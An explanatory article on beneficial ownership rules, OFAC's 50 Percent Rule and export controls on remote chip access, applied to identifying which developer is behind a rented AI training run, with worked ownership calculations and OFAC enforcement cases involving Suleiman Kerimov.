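# Beneficial ownership rules, the OFAC 50 Percent Rule and identifying the developer behind a training run

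## Owners, front companies and the parties to a training run

A beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the company's papers name someone else. Beneficial ownership rules require companies, banks and some other businesses to find out who that individual is. Governments wrote most of these rules to fight money laundering. A related rule in sanctions law is the 50 Percent Rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. Under this rule, sanctions also apply to any company if sanctioned persons together own half or more of it.

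Regulating artificial intelligence now also raises the question of who is behind a company. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and a developer without its own chips can rent them from a cloud provider. A government that wants to license large training runs, or to deny them to particular developers, can therefore turn to the firms that rent out the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that these firms check their customers much as banks do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would tie the checks to licensing, so that only approved users could get enough computing power to train the most capable models.

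The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, took the view in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not get a licence to import an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. BIS closed part of this gap on November 19, 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Whether a data center abroad needs a licence now depends partly on where its customer or the customer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group) has its headquarters, so the data center has to know who owns the customer.

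### How a company hides a person

A company is a legal person. It signs contracts, opens bank accounts, owns property and owes debts in its own name, and its shareholders do not become parties to any of this. People use companies mainly because this separation lets them invest in a business without risking everything else they own. It also means that a supplier can deal with a company for years without learning the name of a single shareholder. A supplier who does ask may get the name of another company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, gives an example involving four countries: the company has its seat in one, was set up by an agent in a second, has a director who lives in a third, and has its shares held by a company from a fourth.

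The *legal owner* is the person or company recorded in the share register as holding the shares. Suppose a small printing company's register shows Ms Lim as the only shareholder, but she holds the shares for her brother, who takes the profits and tells her how to vote. Ms Lim is the legal owner, and her brother is the *beneficial owner*. Under FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), only a natural person can be a beneficial owner, so a search that ends at a holding company has not reached a beneficial owner. A company can have several beneficial owners, including people who control it without holding shares.

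A *nominee* is a shareholder or director in name only, acting for someone else. Ms Lim is one, as is a clerk at a company-services firm who sits on the boards of two hundred companies and signs whatever the clients send. Most countries allow nominees, and they have ordinary business uses. FATF also describes nominees who sell their signatures and know nothing about the company, while a private power of attorney leaves control with the hidden owner. Some nominees sign undated resignation letters in advance so that the owner can dismiss them at any time, even retroactively. Other arrangements have no paperwork at all. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, warns of handshake agreements between relatives or close associates. Its example is two companies that won software contracts from a Russian state agency. Neither company could write the software. Both hired subcontractors,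 and most of the money went on to foreign shell companies.

A *shell company* has no real business, staff or premises. A typical one consists of a registration certificate, a bank account and an address at an agent's office. A *front company* acts for a hidden party and often has a real business. For example, a software firm with thirty employees and genuine clients might also rent chips for a developer who could not rent them openly, and give that developer the passwords. A shell can act as a front, but many shells hide nobody. A holding company that exists only to own shares in other companies may count as a shell and still have its owners' names on public record.

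Shell companies and nominees seem to be the most common ways to hide ownership. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by the FATF and the Egmont Group, the international network of financial intelligence units, drew on 106 cases. Shell companies were a key feature of the schemes, nominees appeared in a large majority of them, and front companies appeared less often. That ranking may not apply to computing, because the study covered cases that authorities had found, and most of them involved money and other assets that a company with no staff can hold. A customer who wants tens of thousands of chips has to persuade a sales team that it has engineers and a use for the chips, so a front company with a real business is probably better suited than an empty shell.

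### What a list of names does, and how a new company gets around it

Governments restrict particular parties mainly by publishing lists of their names. The best-known American list is OFAC's List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. The parties on it are called *blocked persons*. US persons must freeze any blocked person's property that they come to hold, and generally may not deal with blocked persons. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches.

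Unlike seizure, freezing leaves title with the blocked person, who cannot use, sell or withdraw the property without OFAC's permission. The holder must report the property within ten business days. A shipping company that finds it is carrying a blocked person's parcel must keep the parcel and may not send it back. A US cloud provider with a prepayment from a blocked customer would be in much the same position and could not refund the money.

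The Entity List, which BIS keeps, has a narrower effect. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods when anyone on the list is a party to the transaction, but listing does not freeze assets. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Removing a name takes a unanimous vote.

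Both lists identify companies by name. If exporters only compare the name on an order with the names on the list, a listed firm can set up a second firm and order through that one. For a long time the Entity List left this gap open. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a restriction on a listed company covered its branches in the same country, even under another name, because a branch is legally the same company. The restriction did not cover a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, until BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS kept publishing rules to add affiliates, but listed firms could create new ones more easily than BIS could list them, since registering a company takes a form and a fee, while a new listing takes a committee vote and a published rule. In September 2025 BIS adopted a 50 percent ownership standard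 modelled on OFAC's, but it has since suspended the change.

OFAC's list, by design, does not name everyone whom sanctions block. They block most Cuban nationals and every company that the 50 Percent Rule covers, even if their names are not on the list. OFAC also does not certify that a party is off its lists or publish a "safe list" of acceptable parties. A search that finds nothing shows only that the name searched is not on the list.

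### Who takes part in a large training run

A training run feeds data through a model on many chips at once and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. The weights are the product, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere, on far fewer chips, long after the chip rental has ended.

A large AI firm that trains on its own chips in its own building can do all the work itself. It has no outside supplier that could be deceived, so *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* leaves room to treat such in-house computing as a kind of provider with records to keep. In a rented run, as many as eight parties can share the work. The table is written from the point of view of the cloud provider, the firm that sells the computing time.

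| Party | Part in the run | Usual contract with the cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Holds title to the chips | Yes, a lease, unless the provider owns the chips |
| Data-center operator | Runs the building, power and cooling | Yes, unless the provider runs its own site |
| Cloud provider | Sells computing time on the chips | Not applicable |
| Reseller | Buys capacity and sells it on | Yes, if there is one |
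| Customer of record | Signs for the capacity and holds the account | Yes, unless it bought from a reseller |
| Payer | Sends the money | None for merely paying |
| Engineers | Start the job, watch it and repair it | None of their own; they work through the customer's account |
| Recipient of the weights | Ends up with the trained model | None for merely receiving it |

The cloud provider's contracts with the chip owner and the data center cover supply and don't identify who is training a model. Its only contract on the demand side is normally with the customer of record. If the customer buys through a reseller, the provider's contract is with the reseller, and the customer's name may appear only in the reseller's records. A data-center company that rents out space and electricity is a further step away, because its customer is the cloud provider. The term "compute operator" covers any cloud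 provider or data-center company that supplies computing power to customers, so how much an operator can see depends on its place in the chain.

The last three parties in the table are closest to the model. An operator may notice signs of them, such as the name on a bank transfer or the accounts that log in, but it has no agreement with them and so no contractual right to question them. It can only write duties into the customer's contract and hope that the customer answers truthfully. Companies in the middle of the chain can be suspect too. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm, on the Entity List, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

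BIS already separates some of these parties. Its rule on applications to export advanced chips, in the Federal Register (2026) for January 15, distinguishes the ultimate consignee, who receives the hardware, from the "remote end users" who will work on it from elsewhere. The applicant must list the remote end users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The November rule goes further, applying to "direct or indirect access" to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as covering computing supplied "to or for" a restricted company. The word "for" matters because a company can have a model trained for it without opening an account.

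### The developer and the customer

A licence to train a large model, or a ban on training one, applies to the *developer*, the party that decides to train the model, directs the training and receives the result. The operator deals with a customer. If the customer and the developer are the same company, an identity check is enough to identify the developer. But the developer may be someone else, even when the customer is a real company that has valid papers and describes its own registration truthfully. The customer then passes the check, and the operator still does not know whose model it is training.

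*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats a firm link between cloud accounts and particular people and entities as a precondition for licensing developers and enforcing export controls. It warns that AI tools already produce plausible images of fake identity documents and could be used to fake business documents too. But it also notes that very few customers buy computing on this scale, and most of them are large corporations, so a provider can investigate a handful of orders thoroughly instead of investigating every customer.

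Ownership is a natural place to start when identifying the developer behind a training run, because company law and sanctions law already have ways to trace it. But owning a company doesn't establish who directs the run. A developer may own half of a customer without taking part in its work, or may hire a customer it has no stake in to do the training. An operator needs evidence about the run itself to tell these cases apart.

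### Company X

An invented customer makes the problem concrete. Company X, registered in Singapore, asks a cloud provider for enough capacity for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. To get a feel for the size, suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and that the job makes use of 40 percent of that speed. Then

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

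which is about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days.

Holding company H owns 50 percent of X. The other half of X belongs to unrelated investors with less than 10 percent each, so there must be at least six of them. H has the same structure: developer D owns 50 percent, and six or more small investors share the rest. D is an AI developer on a US government list, which means OFAC's list where the question is one of sanctions and the Entity List where it is one of exports. Founder F owns 60 percent of D, and at least five small investors hold the remaining 40 percent. F, H and X are on no list. Read from the top, the chart is:

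F owns 60 percent of D → D owns 50 percent of H → H owns 50 percent of X

The provider has a signed order from X, a Singapore registration number and the name of a director. If it searches the lists for X, it finds nothing. If it asks who X's largest shareholder is and searches for H, it again finds nothing. D appears only one step further up the ownership chain. Even the full ownership chart wouldn't tell the provider whose run this is. D's engineers might be planning to log in to X's account on the first day, or D might be a distant shareholder that doesn't know about the order.

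## How the OFAC 50 Percent Rule counts ownership

If D is on OFAC's list, Company X is blocked, and a US cloud provider may not sell it computing time. This holds even though neither X nor H is on a list and D's economic share of X is only 25 percent (half of a half), because the 50 Percent Rule counts ownership one company at a time, without multiplying the percentages along the chain.

### The wording and its history

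The current version of the 50 Percent Rule dates from August 13, 2014. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), a company is itself a blocked person if blocked persons own it "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more". The consequences are the same as if OFAC had listed the company, even if OFAC has made no decision about it or doesn't know it exists. The rule is still in force, and in an October 26, 2026 update to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), OFAC repeated that US persons generally may not open accounts for companies that are blocked only under this rule.

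The first version, OFAC's *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property*, came out in February 2008. It had the same threshold but considered one blocked person at a time. According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC informally advised companies that it did not add up the stakes of several blocked persons who each held less than 50 percent. Two blocked persons could therefore each own 49 percent of a company without the company being blocked.

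The 2014 revision ended this. FAQ 399 in OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* gives the example of a company in which two blocked persons each own 25 percent. The company is blocked, even if OFAC sanctioned the two owners under different programs, such as one for drug trafficking and the other over the war in Ukraine.

OFAC has since written the rule into the regulations of each sanctions program where it applies, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. A few programs go further. The Cuba program, for example, also blocks some companies because of who controls them. The 50 Percent Rule itself concerns only ownership (FAQ 398), though OFAC has other ways to act against a company that a blocked person controls with a stake below 50 percent.

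### Liability without a list

OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a US person who deals with a blocked company is liable even without knowing, or having any reason to know, that it was blocked. Care and good faith can reduce the penalty. Criminal charges require a wilful violation.

OFAC doesn't publish a separate list of the companies the rule blocks, as the website FinIntegrity points out, so each firm has to work out for itself whether a customer is one of them.

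OFAC expects less research from firms that are further from the customer. Export Law Blog's *That Depends on What the Definition of 50 Percent Is* (2009) quotes OFAC's answer to a bank in the middle of a wire transfer, where the sender and the recipient both held accounts elsewhere. OFAC did not expect the bank to research those two if they were not on the list, and would not penalise it for the transfer unless the bank already had information pointing to a blocked party. The bank did have to look into the ownership structure of its own account holders. The answer covers only wire transfers, but if OFAC reasoned the same way about computing, a cloud provider would have to investigate who owns Company X, and a data-center company that only leases space to that provider probably would not.

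### The count as a procedure

The word "indirectly" in the rule has a particular meaning, which OFAC set out in FAQ 401. A blocked person owns shares indirectly if another company holds them and blocked persons own at least 50 percent of that other company. One can write the whole count as a procedure:

1. Start with a set S that contains every listed person, plus anyone whom sanctions block without listing, such as certain governments.
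2. For each company outside S, add up the shares that members of S hold directly in it.
3. If the total is 50 percent or more, put the company in S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round adds nothing.

In symbols, let w(i, c) be the fraction of company c that i holds directly. Company c joins S when

Σ w(i, c) ≥ 0.5, summed over every i in S.

A company never leaves S once added, so the procedure must eventually stop, and the order in which companies are checked doesn't affect the result. The sum includes only direct holdings, so it counts no share twice. Owning a blocked company does not make the owner blocked.

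OFAC works through five structures in FAQ 401. The table calls the blocked person P because OFAC's label, X, is the customer's name here. The fourth column is an addition to OFAC's examples and gives P's share of the last company, calculated by ordinary multiplication.

| Example | Who owns what | Shares in the last company that count | P's multiplied share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 50% | 25% | B is blocked |
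| 2 | P owns 50% of A and 50% of B; A and B own 25% each of C | 25% + 25% = 50% | 25% | C is blocked |
| 3 | P owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 10% + 40% = 50% | 30% | B is blocked |
| 4 | P owns 50% of A and 25% of B; A and B own 25% each of C | 25% | 18.75% | C is not blocked |
| 5 | P owns 25% of A and 25% of B; A and B own 50% each of C | 0% | 25% | C is not blocked |

In example 4, only A joins the set, so A's 25 percent of C counts but B's 25 percent doesn't. In example 5, the first round adds no companies to the set because P owns only 25 percent of A and of B. Under the rule, P then owns no part of C. The multiplied share is 25 percent in examples 1, 2 and 5, but the last company is blocked only in examples 1 and 2.

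### Cascading and multiplied stakes

Economists often do multiply stakes. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020), a study of the network of Italian companies, defines a shareholder's "integrated ownership" of a company by multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding up the chains. The result reflects how much of the company's dividends would go to that shareholder. The paper distinguishes this from "company control", which a person has if they and the companies they already control together own more than 50 percent of the company.

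OFAC's count is close to Bellomarini and colleagues' test for control, which is a little odd because OFAC says its rule is about ownership and not control. One difference is that OFAC adds together the stakes of all blocked persons. The tests also differ when a blocked person owns exactly 50 percent of a company. OFAC's rule blocks the company, but Bellomarini and colleagues would find no control because the owner cannot outvote the other half.

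The OFAC method could be called cascading, because blocked status passes whole from one tier to the next. Suppose a blocked person owns 50 percent of a first company, which owns 50 percent of a second, which owns 50 percent of a third. The economic interest in the third company is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent,

and the third company is blocked. Adding tiers doesn't help the owner. After ten of them the economic interest is about 0.1 percent and the company at the bottom is still blocked.

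Cascading can also give a lower figure than multiplication. Let the blocked person own 49 percent of each of two holding companies that together own all of a target. The multiplied interest in the target is 49 percent. The rule's figure is zero, since neither holding company joins the set, and the target is not blocked. With a direct stake as well, the gap becomes stranger. A blocked person who holds 49 percent of the target directly, and 49 percent of a holding company that owns the other 51 percent, has an economic interest of

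0.49 + (0.49 × 0.51) ≈ 74 percent,

but only the direct 49 percent counts. If the person splits the ownership of the holding company in the same way, and then that of the next company up, the economic interest can come as close to 100 percent as one likes without any company reaching the threshold.

The 2008 wording did not make any of this obvious. Writing on Export Law Blog in 2009, the lawyer Clif Burns assumed that one should multiply the stakes along a chain of ownership. If a sanctioned person owned 51 percent of a company that owned 51 percent of a bank's customer, the result was 26 percent, so the customer appeared to fall outside the rule. In his other case, a sanctioned person owned all of one shareholder, which had 40 percent of the customer, and 40 percent of another shareholder, which had the remaining 60 percent. That came to 64 percent, so the customer was blocked. Under FAQ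 401, the customer in the first case is blocked and the customer in the second is not, because only the first shareholder's 40 percent counts in the second case.

A reader who signed as "Ex-OFAC" objected to Burns's first answer at the time, arguing that if the sanctioned person can control each tier, blocking the bottom company puts pressure on the minority shareholders, who may then press the sanctioned person to sell down or buy them out. This is probably the best argument for cascading, though it is about control, and it is weaker for a 50 percent owner than for a 51 percent owner.

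Companies that own each other are a harder case, and none of OFAC's five examples includes one. Sayari's *Obfuscation and Sanctions Evasion*, a blog post from a data vendor, describes a loop in Russian company filings from 2019. United Shipbuilding Corporation, which the US Treasury sanctioned in 2014, held 34.86 percent of the Krasnoye Sormovo shipyard. A wholly owned subsidiary of the shipyard held another 57.26 percent. The procedure above adds neither company to the set, because 34.86 percent is too little to add the shipyard, and the subsidiary can be added only after the shipyard is. But the shipyard in effect owned 57.26 percent of itself, and United Shipbuilding held about 82 percent of the rest (34.86 of 42.74 percentage points). Sayari multiplies the stakes around the loop, gets roughly 80 percent, and concludes that firms must treat the shipyard as blocked. Treating it as blocked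 seems safer, but OFAC's examples don't settle the question.

### Company X at 50 percent and at 49

For Company X, the set starts with D. The other listed persons are left out because they own nothing in the chain. H joins the set because D owns 50 percent of it, and X joins because H owns 50 percent of X. Applying the rule again adds no one. F stays outside the set, although it owns most of D. If OFAC had listed F instead of D, the set would have included F, D, H and X, and X would have been blocked even though F's multiplied interest in it is only 15 percent.

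If D sells one percentage point of H, its stake falls to 49 percent and H no longer joins the set. H's half of X then stops counting, so X drops out too. D's economic interest in X falls only from 25 percent to 24.5 percent, and X's staff, plans and order for chips can stay the same. The buyer's identity affects the count only if the buyer is blocked, so even F could buy the shares, since F is on no list. OFAC would probably scrutinize such a sale, because its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) treats transfers to close associates as a possible sign that the seller has given up the property only on paper.

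Under FAQ 402, even a genuine sale must take place entirely outside US jurisdiction and involve no US persons, and it does not release property that a US person has already frozen. Suppose a US provider froze a prepayment from X in March, and in April D sold enough of X to bring blocked ownership below 50 percent. In May the 50 Percent Rule would no longer stop the provider from taking X as a customer, but the provider would have to keep the March payment frozen until OFAC licensed its release or took D off the list. The provider should also check that the sale really happened. It still could not knowingly train a model for D through X, because the ban on dealing with a blocked person covers dealings through an intermediary.

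### A bright line and a cliff

Applying the rule to a complete ownership chart requires only addition. Two compliance officers with the same chart should reach the same answer, and software can run the count for every customer overnight. Under a test of control, they would have to read shareholder agreements and ask about family ties, and they might well still disagree. Davis Polk describes the rule as OFAC's deliberate choice to put clarity and ease of administration ahead of the widest possible reach. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a law firm's article on the 2026 guidance, makes a similar point but adds that firms often have to invest in screening tools before they can apply the rule.

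US persons may generally do business with a foreign company in which blocked persons hold less than 50 percent, as long as the transaction doesn't involve a blocked person. A US company with a blocked minority shareholder may be able to keep operating, but it has to pay any dividend it owes that shareholder into a frozen account.

The drawback of a fixed threshold is that sanctioned owners can avoid the rule by cutting their stakes to just below 50 percent. Viktor Vekselberg, a Russian billionaire whom OFAC sanctioned in April 2018, reduced his holdings in several companies to just under that level. Kharon's *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire Test Treasury’s ‘50 Percent’* (2019) traced the changes through corporate records. Companies in which he held a majority cut their stake in the property developer KORTROS from 74.9 percent to 49 percent. His Renova Group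 cut its stake in a metalworking plant from 89.45 percent to 49.45 percent. Some of the shares in both went to ComplexProm, a consulting firm run by current and former Renova executives.

Vekselberg also transferred his majority stake in SAFINA, a Czech precious-metals refiner, to a company whose owner had held senior posts at Renova businesses. SAFINA then announced that it had "been automatically dropped out of the sanctions regime" and that its relations with banks were back to normal. If the sale was genuine, SAFINA was right that the rule no longer covered it, though share records can't show whether Vekselberg still influenced the company.

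Some evidence suggests that this behaviour is common. Russia.Post's *Study Explores How Russian Billionaires Have Navigated Sanctions* (2026) reports on work by Elena Shvetsova of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, who followed 125 billionaires from February 2022 to January 2025. Among those under the toughest sanctions, 62 percent moved assets to people or entities affiliated with them, compared with 15 percent of those under no sanctions. The gap is large, but it doesn't show how much of the reshuffling was due to OFAC's threshold, because the sanctions came from several governments at once and fell most often on the richest, who already had more assets abroad to protect. Shvetsova concedes that sanctions may not explain all of the reshuffling.

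OFAC can make the 50 percent threshold irrelevant for a particular company by listing it by name. It had done this with En+ Group, the energy and metals company of another Russian billionaire, Oleg Deripaska. According to En+ Group's 2019 announcement of its removal from the list, Deripaska had to give up control as well as reduce his stake below 50 percent, and independent directors had to form a majority on the board. OFAC can list only companies it already knows about, so listing is little help with a newly registered holding company.

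At 50 percent and above, the rule can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. H and X each have at least six small investors with no connection to D, and the companies they invested in would be frozen along with D's interest. Andrew Intrater, a cousin of Vekselberg, challenged the rule's constitutionality in court in July 2019 after the sanctions on Vekselberg froze investment funds that Intrater ran.

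### The data the count needs

To count ownership, a provider needs to know who owns shares in its customer, how much each shareholder holds, and the same information for every shareholder that is itself a company, up to the individuals at the top. It then has to match those names against OFAC's list, where spellings vary and people share names. It also needs to know what share of the votes and profits each class of stock carries. OFAC's guidance refers to owning an "interest" of 50 percent and doesn't explain how to count shares when one class has most of the votes and another most of the profits.

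A compliance guide on JD Supra advises firms to assess ownership at the time of the transaction and warns that later changes can also create exposure. Firms would therefore need to check more than once during a 90-day training run, since H's owners could change in the second month.

A provider doesn't always need the full ownership chart. If people who are clearly not blocked directly own more than half of a company, the remaining share is too small to reach the 50 percent threshold, whoever owns it. This doesn't work for X, because its small investors hold exactly half. Even if the provider confirms that none of them is blocked, it still has to find out who owns H.

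Commercial databases do much of this tracing. The best known is probably Orbis, from Moody's. According to a vendor's text on FinTech Connect, it shows corporate family trees, beneficial owners and indirect links to companies that are "sanctioned-by-extension". Such products are in demand because there is so much ownership to trace. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study that found 71 companies controlled by sanctioned oligarchs operating through about 1,800 affiliates in 100 countries. Rekonstrukce státu's *Mapping Russian Influence in EU Procurement* (2023) examined suppliers to European governments and found that most ownership ties to sanctioned persons ran through two or more companies, so a buyer who asked only for a supplier's direct shareholders would have missed most of them.

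A database can show that someone owns part of a company without showing how much. OpenSanctions' *Down the ownership chain* (2026) explains that its open database marks every company in a sanctioned party's ownership chain and applies no threshold, because reliable ownership figures are rare in most of the countries where they matter. One example is Yakhonty Kursk, a Russian company registered in November 2023 that is on no sanctions list. One of its major shareholders is a hotel management company half-owned by Eugeny Giner, whom Ukraine sanctioned in 2022. If Giner were on OFAC's list, the hotel company would be blocked, because his 50 percent stake is just enough to meet the threshold. Whether Yakhonty Kursk was blocked too would depend on the size of the hotel company's stake, and "major" could mean 30 percent or 60.

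Official registers can be just as vague. The United Kingdom's public register of people with significant control gives stakes in bands, such as 25 to 50 percent. Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, used the midpoint of each band to estimate who ultimately controls 4.2 million British companies. Midpoints are reasonable for a statistical study but could be badly wrong for OFAC's count, because a blocked holder in that band might have 26 percent or 49 percent. If another blocked holder had 20 percent, their combined stake would be 46 percent, below the threshold, or 69 percent, well above it. Shareholders with 25 percent or less don't have to appear in the register on account of their shares, so three blocked persons with 20 percent each could own 60 percent of a company without being named.

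A provider that cannot trace every share in a company can sometimes still determine whether the company is blocked. Let b be the share that the provider knows blocked persons hold and u the share it cannot trace. The company is blocked if b is at least 50 percent and not blocked if b + u is below 50 percent. Otherwise, its status is undetermined. For a chain of companies, the provider can run the count twice, treating every untraced holder as unblocked the first time and as blocked the second. If the customer's status is the same both times, the untraced holdings don't affect it.

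They do matter for X. If H refuses to name its owners, b is zero and u is 50 percent, which is just enough that X could be blocked. OFAC has no rule that treats an untraced share as either blocked or clean, so the provider acts lawfully if X is not blocked and is liable if it is. With 32,000 chips at stake, it would be sensible to insist on an answer from H. Even if H truthfully answered that D holds 49 percent, the provider would still need to check H's other owners, because blocked investors holding just 1 percent of H between them would bring its blocked ownership to 50 percent, and X would then be blocked too.

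## When control matters although ownership is below 50 percent

A sale to Company X can be unlawful even if blocked persons together own less than 50 percent of it. OFAC sanctions also cover any property in which a blocked person has an interest, and a person can have an interest in property without owning a share of the company that holds it.

### Property interests and the 50 Percent Rule

OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022) block property that is in a blocked person's name or in which a blocked person has an interest. They define an interest as "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect" (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 589.321*). They define property almost as broadly, to include money, shares, debts, goods, intangible assets, and future or contingent interests. If D had an option to buy the weights of X's model after training, that option would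 probably count as an interest in the weights.

The 50 Percent Rule rests on the same concept. Under *§ 589.411 Entities owned by one or more persons*, blocked persons who own half or more of a company have an interest in all of its property, so nobody has to show that these persons have a link to a particular asset. If they own less than half, that interest is no longer automatic, but a blocked person can still have an interest in a particular asset or contract.

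Luminar, a US maker of laser sensors for cars, is an example. Global Sanctions' *US company seeks OFAC licence to continue with restructuring* (2026) reports that OFAC blocked a 5 percent interest in the shares of Luminar's parent because it traced the money to the sanctioned Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov. A 5 percent interest is far too small to block the company itself, but when Luminar went through bankruptcy, it said it needed an OFAC licence before it could cancel those shares.

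OFAC says that the 50 Percent Rule concerns only ownership. Under its Darfur sanctions regulations, in the text on CustomsMobile, a company is not blocked solely because a blocked person leads or controls it. A US cloud provider could therefore deal with a company whose chief executive is a blocked person with no shares, although OFAC warns that the provider could not accept a contract signed by that executive. But if the blocked person supplied the company's money, put the shares in a cousin's name and still decides what the company buys, that control is evidence that the blocked person never gave up the property. The two cases can be hard to distinguish, and firms have paid large penalties for getting it wrong.

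### Heritage Trust

Kerimov, a member of the upper house of the Russian parliament, came under US sanctions on April 6, 2018. Nine months earlier, Citigroup had set up Heritage Trust in Delaware with money that originated from him, according to Bloomberg's *Citi Oversaw $1 Billion for Trust US Tied to Sanctioned Oligarch* (2025). The trust held its investments through companies. For the Luminar stake, the chain was:

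Heritage Trust → Definition Services (British Virgin Islands) → Prosperity Investments (Guernsey) → GVA Auto (Delaware) → Luminar shares

Kerimov's name appears nowhere in the trust. In June 2022 OFAC notified the trust, which then held about $1.3 billion, that its assets were blocked property. OFAC had concluded that Kerimov kept an interest in the trust after he was listed, and that he had used relatives, advisers and layers of companies to hide it. According to OFAC, the notice came just before the trust could liquidate its assets and move them out of the United States.

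The finding about the trust also changed the ownership count for the companies below it. *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine*, an analysis by the consultancy Comsure, explains that the 50 percent threshold applies to companies, while any interest of a blocked person in a trust blocks the whole trust. That interest put Heritage Trust in the starting set of the counting procedure, and the companies it owned were then blocked under the ordinary count.

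The trust's grantor, Kuncha Kerimova, disputes all of this and sued OFAC in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025). She describes the trust as a way to share her own wealth with her descendants, and points out that the trust agreement names Kerimov as a prohibited person who may not receive anything. She also complains that she has no way to contest the decision. OFAC has a procedure for removing names from its list, but it never put the trust on the list.

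### Three penalties for relying on formal ownership

GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed the Luminar stake. According to the penalty notice OFAC (2025) published on June 12, 2025, GVA's senior managers made two visits to Kerimov's estate in France in 2016. Kerimov agreed to invest, and his nephew Nariman Gadzhiev agreed on the amount of $20 million on his behalf. The notice does not name the US company, but ICIJ's *Venture capital firm hit with $216 million penalty for egregious violations* (2025) identifies it as Luminar.

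After OFAC listed Kerimov in 2018, GVA's lawyers advised that Prosperity was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned half of it. OFAC says that conclusion was wrong. The lawyers also warned GVA that no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov, even indirectly, but GVA kept consulting his nephew, Gadzhiev. It moved the stake from Prosperity to Definition in December 2018, tried to sell it in 2019 and 2020, and prepared to distribute the shares in 2021. In the 2019 attempt, GVA sent Gadzhiev the terms for his reaction before formally proposing them to the trust's US fiduciary, who had the legal authority to approve the sale.

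OFAC found that GVA had violated the sanctions wilfully and imposed the statutory maximum of $215,988,868. Of that, $214 million was for the four dealings and the rest was for an incomplete answer to a subpoena. GVA produced about 173 documents and certified that it had finished, but two years later it found some 1,300 more.

IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, buys and runs data centers. Definition committed $50 million to one of IPI's funds in 2017 and 2018. According to OFAC's settlement notice (2025), a senior member of IPI's investment committee met Gadzhiev in San Francisco and then spent an afternoon with Kerimov at his estate in Nice.

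After the listing, IPI did much of what a compliance manual would recommend. It hired outside counsel with sanctions experience, screened the names in the trust documents and found no matches, and obtained a written statement that Kerimov had no affiliation with Definition or its owners. Counsel advised that IPI did not have to block the account, because Kerimov did not formally own half of Definition. But IPI had not told counsel about the meetings, or that its senior member knew Gadzhiev was Kerimov's representative. Over the next four years, IPI and Definition exchanged payments for 18 capital calls, 20 profit distributions and 13 management fees. OFAC counted 51 apparent violations and settled for $11,485,352, or 80 percent of the base penalty.

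A week later OFAC (2025) announced a settlement with an attorney and former US government official who had served as fiduciary of a family trust. OFAC names neither the attorney nor the Russian oligarch who had supplied almost all of the trust's money. One relative of the oligarch was the trust's grantor but had no occupation and no income except from him. Another relative, whom OFAC calls the Proxy, had no formal authority but regularly spoke for the oligarch in dealings with investors and fiduciaries.

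The attorney consulted several law firms after the oligarch's listing in April 2018. One investigated and concluded that the trust did not appear to be blocked, at least partly because it understood that the Proxy had no real role in running it. OFAC held that the attorney should have known from personal experience what the Proxy's continued role meant. The attorney authorised payments, transfers and other acts that amounted to 122 apparent violations. The settlement was $1,092,000, about 17 percent of the base penalty, and OFAC gave credit for substantial cooperation throughout the investigation.

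In each case, lawyers had reviewed the formal structure and found nothing blocked, but the client had met the oligarch and knew things about him that the documents didn't show. The penalties seem to depend on how much each party knew. GVA knew whom it was dealing with and had a written warning, while OFAC accused IPI and the attorney only of having reason to know. But these are OFAC's accounts, and a settlement doesn't test them in court.

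### The 2026 guidance on sham transactions

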